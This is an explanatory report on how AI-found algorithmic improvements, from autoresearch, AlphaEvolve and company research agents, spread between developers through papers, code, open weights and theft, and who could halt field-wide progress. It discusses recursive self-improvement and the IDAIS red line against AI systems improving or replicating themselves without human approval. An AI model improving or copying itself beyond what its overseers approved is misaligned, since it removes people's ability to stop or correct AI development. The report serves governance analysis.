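# How AI-discovered algorithmic improvements spread between developers, and who could stop field-wide progress

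## What is an algorithmic improvement, and when has a developer lost control of it?

An algorithmic improvement is a new method, or a piece of design know-how, that gets more capability from the same computing power, or the same capability from less. Here the term mostly refers to improvements in large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which developers build by adjusting billions of numbers until a network predicts text well. Building one takes computing power, data and methods. Developers have to pay for more computing power every time, but once somebody has found a method, anyone who understands it can use it without paying for the search again.

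AI systems now do a growing share of that searching. Their discoveries can spread between companies as other ideas do, so it is unclear who, if anyone, could stop AI progress across the whole field. The answer depends largely on what "improvement" and "control" mean.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, gives a detailed account of algorithmic improvements. It calls them "algorithmic insights" and sorts them by the stage at which they act. Some, such as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, change how developers train a model. Others are applied after the main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Still others make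 a finished model cheaper or better in use. The definition excludes computing power, raw data and the models themselves. It also excludes textbook knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation.

A bakery can illustrate the main terms. If a baker finds that a preheated iron pot bakes the same loaf in half the oven time, that is like an *algorithmic improvement*, which achieves the same result with less computing power. The *training recipe* is the full set of choices about a model's network design, data, training procedure and schedule, like everything the baker decides about the loaf, from the flour to the order of the steps and the heat. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used on it, so a bakery that buys a second oven and halves its baking time has four times its old capacity. The *weights* are the learned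 numbers that make up a trained model. They correspond to the loaf, except that anyone who has them can copy them without limit and they never go stale. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, much as a competitor might buy the baker's bread every morning and adjust his own dough until the taste matches.

### What a better method is worth

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, count one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same test result with half the computing power. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on standard collections of text, and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed result had halved about every eight months.

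With a halving time of 8 months, the computing power needed for a given result halves 1.5 times a year. A result that took 100 units of computing power in January therefore takes about 35 the next January, and a fixed budget goes 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as far. After two years, it goes 2^(24/8) = 8 times as far. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 5.3 and 1.8 times. Developers have also been buying more hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, has grown roughly fivefold a year. Combined with the 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, that makes effective compute grow about fourteenfold a year.

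The estimate rests on a scaling law, an equation that ties a model's prediction error L to its number of adjustable parameters N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The remaining letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time, as if better methods made every parameter and every word of text count for more, and fitted the growth rates to the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two gains multiply. If effective N doubles in time T_N and effective D in time T_D, effective compute doubles in time T, where 1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. If both double every 16 months, for instance, effective compute doubles every eight months.

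The figure covers only the main phase of training, so gains from later fine-tuning or better prompting are additional. It is also an average over a period of uneven progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing power, to the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, to the transformer. At small scales the measured gains are much smaller. The 2.8 figure is therefore not a reliable forecast for next year. For the question of control, the unevenness matters more than the average, because a single idea can account for a very large part of the value.

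### Three ways AI can improve AI

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI that helps make better AI, but writers use it loosely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) deliberately applies it to everything from an AI that edits its own files to one that builds an entirely new system, whether humans do nearly all of the work or none of it. That broad definition suits a paper on growth rates, but it doesn't distinguish cases where someone controls the process from cases where no one does, which matters a great deal for governance.

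The simplest case is a system that changes itself. A language model working as an agent relies on a "harness", the instructions, tools, memory and code that let it carry out tasks, and the agent can rewrite parts of that harness. Whoever runs the agent can withdraw its permission to edit files or switch it off. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and found that nearly all of them describe set-ups in which an automatic test scores each change and people still audit the outcome. Loops with no human review were rare, at least in published work.

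In the next case, the system helps to train its successor. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the end point as an AI system that designs and develops the next one entirely on its own, and adds that the company had not reached it. Here too, people can stop the process, because a company pays for the computers and starts the training run, and its management can decide against the next one. Anthropic considers a pause by one laboratory achievable immediately.

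Improvement also happens across the field, as each developer builds on what the others have found. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a newsletter essay, contrasts this with the older picture of one machine rewriting itself. It describes a great many specialised tools that each make research somewhat easier, and that researchers use to make the next tools. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about automated AI research, where gains build up across systems rather than within one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any reusable product of AI work as a carrier of improvement, whether it is a software tool, a paper or a proof, provided that it saves later effort for the same system or another.

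Suppose company A publishes a faster training procedure, and company B uses it to train a better coding model. University researchers then use B's model to write software that runs networks more efficiently, and A adopts the software. Each of them could have withheld its own contribution but could not have stopped the others, who would probably have found a substitute eventually. By default, nobody has authority over the whole sequence, though a government or a treaty might create one. Anthropic accordingly expects little from pausing alone, which it says would change who the front-runner is.

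A well-known proposal has the same gap. In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems that match or exceed it, without explicit human approval and help. This rule, from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), fits self-editing agents and successor training because in both cases it is fairly clear whose approval is missing. But in the example of A, B and the university, people approved every step, so the field can advance without anyone breaking the rule. The scientists also asked for national registration of large training runs and for multilateral institutions, which amounts to asking for the authority that is missing in that example.

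### Using, excluding, stopping

Control over an improvement consists of three powers: to use it, to keep others from using it, and to stop its further development. The same developer usually holds all three at first.

Suppose a company's engineers find a way to train models with half the computing power. While only they know the method, the company has all three powers. It can use the method, keep others from using it, and end its development by shelving the project, at least until someone elsewhere has the same idea. Then one of the engineers joins a competitor and explains the method. The company can still use it as before, but it can no longer keep the competitor from using it, unless perhaps a court helps, and it has no say in how the competitor develops it further. If the company later stops using it because it worries about where the method is leading, it gives up its own use without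 stopping the competitor's.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat theft of an insight as a loss of confidentiality, which is what security professionals call the power to exclude. Their term "availability" is close to the power to use. They have no standard term for the power to stop everyone else, probably because a firm guarding a trade secret seldom needs one.

When a developer has lost control therefore depends on which kind of control is meant. It loses commercial control when it can no longer keep others from using the method. It loses the power to halt work on the method once even one other developer has the method, has the means to continue with it, and does not answer to the first. A licence that allowed the owner to call a stop could in principle let others use the method without ending the owner's power to halt that work, but it would bind only those who had signed it.

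Some AI researchers recognise that developers can easily lose exclusive control of a capability. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and non-profits, held in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Competitive advantage was the most common reason for keeping models internal, raised in 12 interviews. Another, raised in six, was that capabilities could spread, since outsiders with access to a model can reverse-engineer or distil it.

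### What makes an improvement easy to lose

How long a developer can exclude others from an improvement depends on the improvement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties. Four affect how hard it is to protect: its size and complexity, how many people need access to it, the medium it exists in, and its observability, meaning whether outsiders can infer it from how a system behaves. The other two affect its value to others: its transferability to other models and tasks, and its shelf life, meaning the time before it goes out of date or another party discovers it independently.

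Two of their examples lie near opposite ends of the range. One is the discovery that adding "let's think step by step" to a question can change how some language models tackle it. This has been public since 2022, but a company could have found it first and kept it secret. The other is a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code.

| Property | "Let's think step by step" | Training pipeline |
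|---|---|---|
| Size | Five words, which anyone can remember | Too long to memorise or dictate |
| Access | Everyone who writes instructions for the model | Many engineers, though most need only their own part |
| Medium | Memory, messages, the instructions themselves | Code, settings, documents, and the experience of the staff |
| Observability | High, since the answers show the steps | Low, though speed and test scores give hints |
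| Transferability | Works on some other models at no cost | Partly tied to one company's hardware and software |
| Shelf life | Short, since others may stumble on it | Longer as a whole, though single parts date quickly |

The pipeline is much the safer of the two against a thief who wants all of it, but it exists in several forms, and each can leak separately. An engineer who could never steal the code can still remember which design choices mattered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grouped some views of the experts they consulted under insights as ideas, a category that includes both what a person could pass on in a 30-minute call and the knowledge of what does *not* work. A competitor with good engineers may need little more than that, because it can write its own code.

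The most valuable improvements also don't tend to be the ones that take longest to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer, which is short enough for someone to reveal in conversation at a party. The transformer accounts for most of the measured efficiency gains up to 2023.

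### Stolen weights and stolen methods

Weights are a file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. A thief who gets them has a working model the same day, which he can run or train further. But he has only one model from one generation. If efficiency keeps improving at the historical rate, a developer can train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the computing power.

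A stolen method works on every model that the recipient trains afterwards. Suppose it doubles efficiency, and the recipient uses 10 units of computing power on its next model, 30 on the one after and 90 on the third. Those models will perform as well as models trained with 20, 60 and 180 units without the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and illustrate it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who had obtained that technique before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made every later language model of their own far more usable. Stealing a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so the two kinds of theft overlap somewhat.

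The advantage depends on the resources a group already has. A training recipe is of little use to a group without the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, though the group can still sell it to someone who has all three. A group needs far fewer resources to use a stolen model.

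## What improvements has AI-assisted research found, and which of them became public?

Most of the publicly documented improvements that AI agents have found come from one simple procedure, the automated search loop. A person gives an agent some training code, a fixed budget for each experiment and a score to improve. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. It reads the code, its instructions and the results so far.
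2. It chooses a change, such as a different learning rate or an extra connection in the network, and edits the code.
3. It trains a small model for a short time.
4. It scores the trained model.
5. It keeps the change if the score has improved, and otherwise restores the previous code.

The loop only works where a computer can score a result quickly and with little compute, as it can with training speed and prediction error. People still choose the research directions, partly because a direction's value is hard to score this way.

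### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that runs this loop on a single graphics processor. According to Data Science Dojo, the agent edits a file of about 630 lines, and the user guides it with plain-English instructions in a second file. Every training run lasts exactly five minutes regardless of the network's size, according to Garry's List. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen before, and lower is better.

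Karpathy left an agent running for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes.

The agent had experimented on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then tested whether its changes also helped a 24-layer model from nanochat, his public project for training small language models cheaply. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) measures progress by how long a machine with eight H100 processors takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on 22 tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 at the time, while two hours on the eight processors now cost about $48.

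With the agent's changes, the time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy's *Leaderboard* (2026) credits the whole gain to autoresearch. According to its notes, the only setting that changed in the launch command was the amount of training text, which fell from 9.5 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter to 8.7. If each training step took as long as before, 0.17 of the 0.22 hours saved came from the improved model needing less text.

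The result probably isn't due to luck. Scores vary slightly between identical training runs, and three of the seven runs behind the previous record scored below GPT-2's 0.2565, although the average of all seven passed it. The five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690, higher than the best of those seven.

Some of the changes corrected oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism, which weighs how much each earlier word matters for the next one. The value embeddings, another part of the network, had no regularisation, a constraint that keeps learned numbers from growing too large. Other changes retuned the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's numbers during training) and the network's starting values.

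The previous record came from a change of dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or by 27%. That one change, found by a person, saved more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes combined. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before another contributor found one from NVIDIA that worked.

### New ideas or old tuning?

Critics on a programmers' forum objected that autoresearch had reinvented automated tuning, which researchers have used for years. In Bayesian optimisation, for instance, a program builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses it to pick the next trial. One critic thought this method would have found most of the agent's changes much faster.

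Karpathy replied that a language model learns from each result and can rewrite any of the code, though he acknowledged that without more specific instructions it drifts towards something like tuning. As evidence, he cited a second round that cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65 and included new network components as well as new settings. But he had told the agent to look for ideas in another public project, so the agent's contribution was to choose, adapt and test them.

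The critics seem right about much of the first round. But a conventional tuner can only adjust settings that somebody has listed for it, and nobody had listed the missing scaling factor. As far as the public evidence shows, neither side has compared the two methods on the same budget.

The code spread quickly. By 10 June 2026 it had 12,439 forks, or copies on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to legost.in's *autoresearch*. The forks show interest in the code but give little evidence of how many people found improvements with it. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the program overnight and reported a 19% better validation score on a model of his own, according to Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch*.

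Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger experiment that tested originality directly. The AI company let two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, work for about two weeks on a public contest to train a small model to a target error in as few steps as possible. The agents could change the optimiser, its schedule and a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 processor-hours, their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990.

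In one phase, the agents could only test ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of those ideas beat the baseline. The winning recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a method a human contributor had posted publicly. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only when it read the newest proposals after the staff restarted it. The staff intervened about 100 times in all, often just to see what the agents were doing.

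Prime Intellect regards its result as a lower bound because the set-up was rough, and developers have since released stronger models. The result is still fairly good evidence that the agents of spring 2026 depended on other people's ideas.

Human researchers also depend on published ideas. In the same contest's older track, which scores training time, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. One analysis of the 77 records attributed a 6.7-fold speed-up to ideas that entrants took directly from papers and software libraries, 3.0-fold to ideas they adapted, and 1.6-fold to new inventions. Multiplied together, these factors roughly match the total speed-up of 31-fold. Four records were credited to an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four involved a deep idea, but recent human records were similar.

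If most progress comes from importing and combining ideas, an agent that does only this can still contribute a lot, and each published method gives other developers' agents another idea to try.

### Larger and broader searches

The clearest public case of an AI-found improvement at full scale predates autoresearch. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* described a system that keeps a pool of candidate programs, has Gemini models alter the promising ones, and scores the new versions automatically. One change it found made a matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

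The second figure is much smaller because the routine is only part of the work. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the routine's time by 19%, so a 1% saving overall implies that it had taken about a twentieth of the total time. A 1% saving is still a lot of money for a company that trains very large models.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google published AlphaEvolve's method but kept its code private. Outside programmers soon wrote an open-source version, OpenEvolve, and Google later offered AlphaEvolve to some of its cloud customers.

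ASI-Evolve (2026), a system from an academic group, applied a similar loop to more of the training recipe. It also gives the agent a store of human knowledge and adds a step that extracts lessons from each experiment. The group reported 105 successful designs for linear attention, a form of attention that takes less computation on long texts. The best beat DeltaNet, a human design, by 0.97 points on average. The data-cleaning methods the system found raised average test scores by 3.96 points. These improvements changed the model's design and training data, not just its settings, although the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

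Another 2026 experiment divided the recipe among specialist agents, which shared a record of every trial, including crashes. After the initial set-up, the agents ran 1,197 trials without people choosing proposals or repairing failures. They raised the test score of a 12-layer nanochat model by 38.7%. They gained much less on two other tasks, lowering error by 0.81% in a contest for very compact language models and cutting the time to train an image classifier by 4.59%. The gains probably differed partly because some starting recipes left more room for improvement. The researchers say the agents applied and combined known techniques.

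Small experiments can also mislead. A change that helps in the first five minutes of training might do harm over a month, and some settings depend on the size of the model. Karpathy's notes describe how he tuned the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment) on a 12-layer model, then found that a 26-layer model needed twice as much. The autoresearch changes still helped when the model's depth doubled, but even that larger model costs less than $50 to train.

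### What companies report about their own research

Companies could run the same loops on much larger models, but they disclose far less about them. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same code, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible without failing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

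The 52-fold figure depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models' results with each other, and with a person's on the same task, is more informative. Anthropic published the speed-up multiples without the rewritten code, so outsiders can't tell which changes produced them or whether any would help elsewhere.

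In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Scale was again a problem, because the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

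OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes research activity more than discoveries. It announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

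OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, found that agents were better at some parts of research than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The coding failures matter because much of the value of a new method lies in making it work in a company's own software.

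Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, trying to measure how much faster the company's models were improving, which success on assigned tasks doesn't show. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

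METR's estimate depends on the method used. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A LessWrong user argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too, yet OpenAI's November charts show experiments per researcher levelling off while its use of agents rose sharply. This is a reasonable objection to taking METR's figure at face value, though researchers could be running better experiments instead of more of them.

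In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind initially reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One Gemini model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

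Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have meant something broader than the October report measured. AI could also have contributed a lot to the gains without making them come faster, if progress was getting harder. The October report deserves more weight for now because it includes measurements.

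The table sets out what each case made public.

| Case | Reported result | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 2.02 to 1.80 hours | The tool and the improved training code; the record run used a private version of the tool |
| Prime Intellect | 2,990 to 2,930 steps | Code, settings, agents' notes and logs of about 10,000 runs |
| AlphaEvolve | 1% off Gemini's training time | Method; Google's system and training code stayed private |
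| ASI-Evolve | Best design 0.97 points above DeltaNet | Method and code |
| Specialist agents | 0.81% to 38.7%, depending on the task | Method and results |
| Anthropic's speed test | About 3-fold to about 52-fold | Headline results and an outline of the test |
| OpenAI's two reports | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks completed | Statistics and how it measured them |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No significant speed-up, later "major factor" | Headline findings |

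### How secrecy biases the public sample

The cases with open code involve small models, and the companies with the largest models mostly publish statistics. This could make AI's discoveries look more like tuning than they are, because a company would want to keep an important new training method secret. Successful searches are also more likely to be published. Readers seldom learn how many searches found nothing, so the public cases could make AI-assisted research look more productive than it is. Prime Intellect is an exception because it published its full logs.

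There is direct evidence that companies withhold useful material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This doesn't show that AI produced the redacted information, which could equally be human ideas or plans for computing power.

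Headline numbers can also be misleading. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two, with a caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators.

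The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra interprets the later evidence as showing that Anthropic has passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

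Companies can have incentives to overstate or understate how much AI speeds up their research. Investors like to hear that it is speeding up, while a safety threshold gives a company some reason to report a number just under it. The public record is therefore a poor guide to the best internal methods. It is much more informative about how the search works, and a competitor can run that search on its own code without knowing what anyone else's agents found.

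## How do papers, code and open weights carry improvements to others?

A developer can publish an improvement as a paper, as code or in open weights. A paper explains the idea, code contains the working details, and open weights contain the trained model, so each saves the recipient a different part of the work.

A paper is often most useful for showing that an approach works. Research involves many failed attempts, and a competitor who knows which approach succeeded can skip most of them. But papers tend to leave out practical details, such as how to spread a training run over thousands of processors. When OpenAI announced its large language model GPT-3 in May 2020, it neither released nor explained its training software. NVIDIA engineers and their collaborators later published much of what was missing.

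Code has to specify such details in order to run. They can be as small as the scaling factor that autoresearch found missing from nanochat. Someone reading a general description would probably never have noticed it. Anyone who copies code also copies its mistakes, but can then correct them.

Recipients of open weights can run the model without training it, or train it further for a small fraction of what it cost to build. Weights also reveal some of the methods behind them, because running a network requires knowing its layout. In February 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released an open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and described its design. Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen3.5* that the model combines linear attention with a "mixture of experts", which uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at any one step. Weights reveal far less about the training data or the experiments that failed.

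An open model can reveal the design of a closed one. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that a small open model from Alibaba already used the architecture planned for the company's next generation of models. The closed flagship of that generation came out nearly three months later.

A company can switch off a paid service, but it can't delete copies of a model that others have downloaded. The Qwen3.5 file takes up 807 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Licences give developers only a little control over these copies. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, a large model released in October 2026, requires products to display the words "Built with Muse" and companies with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate separate terms. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, expects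 many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Papers are no easier to recall, because their readers have already learned the idea. Once a developer publishes an improvement, it therefore can't keep others from using it or stop their progress.

### One method's route to general use

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, spread through papers, code and open weights. It is a type of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

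The training software needs to know whether an answer was better than expected. The standard method at the time used a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the expected score. GRPO does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer's score r_i with the average of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

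Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The method doesn't have to train a second network, which saves a good deal of memory and computing power.

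DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, in a paper about a small mathematics model. The model's score on a standard set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Alibaba's Qwen team was using the method by September. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, along with its weights and a paper, and interest in the method became much wider. By the end of that month, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had added GRPO to its free training library.

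In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a revised version of GRPO called DAPO. One of its changes was to skip questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since the advantage A is then zero for every answer and the model learns nothing. They used DAPO to train one of Alibaba's open models and, with half as many training steps, beat DeepSeek's result on a model of the same size. Microsoft used GRPO to train a small reasoning model in April, and the French company Mistral used a modified version in June.

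The process took 16 months, but most of the adoption came in the last five. GRPO's equation had been public for almost a year before R1 gave people a strong reason to use it. R1's fame, its open weights and the free library all arrived at about the same time, so it's hard to say which mattered most. By March, one company was using DeepSeek's method to improve a third company's model. DeepSeek could have abandoned GRPO that spring without slowing the other companies' work.

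### How smaller releases add up

GPT-3 had spread in a similar way, but more slowly. OpenAI published a paper about it and kept the weights private. A study from late 2022 found that other developers had built nine comparable models before May 2022, none with widely available weights. These developers all changed the size or design instead of copying GPT-3 exactly, probably in part because a novel result attracts more attention. Then Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, to researchers who applied for it.

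The main obstacle was computing power, which cost each project between $1 million and $10 million. The study estimated that computing made up 87% of total spending on computing and salaries, with a 90% interval of 64% to 98%. The next obstacle was finding engineers who could keep such a large training run working.

Other people's releases lowered the second obstacle. NVIDIA had published Megatron-LM, free software for training large models, in September 2019, and OPT-175B and at least three other projects used it. Many papers added details of how to train large models. Smaller models such as GPT-2 were open to inspection, and volunteers published large collections of text. The study called this a "diffusion cascade", in which each release fills a gap until a team with enough computers can build something close to the secret model. It judged software tools the most important contribution,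 followed by the accumulated details in papers.

A company that keeps only its weights secret can still help others reproduce its model if it publishes the tools and training details.

Delaying publication probably slowed the spread of improvements. The study estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind, Google's sister company, could have published its paper on the large language model Gopher nine months earlier. Its best guess was that GPT-3 sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months. That estimate is based on computing trends and a few conversations with researchers, and its uncertainty range is one to 18 months.

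Since 2022, the leading companies have published less about their methods, as the study expected, and open models have come much closer to the frontier. OPT-175B came out two years after GPT-3, whereas Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies now supply most of those models. According to Lambert, more than 20 Chinese models would have ranked above the best Western open model in October 2026 without recent releases from Meta and the American start-up Reflection.

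### Do visible solutions speed up progress?

Researchers can use programming contests to measure some of the effect of openness. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. In every field, records came in bursts with long stalls between them.

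Their explanation is that innovators sometimes start afresh and sometimes refine the best existing solution. A successful fresh start gives everyone something new to refine, and records follow quickly until the easy refinements run out. But nobody can refine a solution they can't see, so the theory predicts fewer records where leaders hide their work.

Yin and Wang tested this on 19 contests in which people had submitted 45,914 programs for NP-hard problems, which have no known fast and exact solution. In the earlier contests, everyone could see the leading programs at all times. In the later ones, the leading programs were hidden for the first two days. Yin and Wang compared this hidden phase with the first two days of the fully open contests and with the open phase of the same contest. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many record-setting events over the same interval.

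This is good evidence that visibility helps people build on each other's work, since the second comparison involves the same contest and problem. It doesn't show that openness makes AI progress 2.3 times as fast. The figure counts records regardless of size, and a participant who can see the leading program can set a record with a trivial change. Contest attempts were also cheap and quickly scored, while a full-scale training run can take months and cost a great deal of money. AI companies also hire each other's staff, which contestants couldn't do.

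The nine fields included 385 AI tasks, but Yin and Wang didn't use them to test openness. They only predict that their findings apply to frontier AI. The closest match in AI is probably the public contest to train a small model quickly, where most of the speed-up came from borrowed or adapted ideas.

In data-science contests with hidden solutions, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steeply. In the theory, the holder's chance of a new record after n attempts is proportional to 1/ln n, and everyone else's to 1/n. Between the 100th and 10,000th attempts, the holder's chance therefore halves, while everyone else's falls a hundredfold. If AI companies are at all like these contestants, secrecy slows the field but widens the leader's advantage, which gives a leader a strong commercial reason to stop publishing.

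### The move towards secrecy

Google DeepMind had published some of the field's best-known research, but it tightened its publication rules in 2025. The Financial Times reported that April that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-3 on it.

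DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The embargo alone has a fairly modest effect. If methods double in efficiency every eight months, a follower who missed every improvement for six months would need about 2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7 times as much computing power to keep up, and the embargo covers only some of one company's papers. A strict review could matter more, because it can block a paper permanently. Secrecy may also hurt DeepMind. Nolan reports that more staff began leaving at about the time it tightened the rules, and an analyst suspects a connection.

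Companies also hold back whole models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which has advanced cyber abilities, to selected institutions and companies (Tanabe, 2026, *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. A Chinese summary of her story, IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), adds that both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

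AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a company with a model that speeds up research has little commercial reason to sell the same help to its competitors. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help people find and fix problems with a model's behaviour. It would also give competitors a better research tool with each release.

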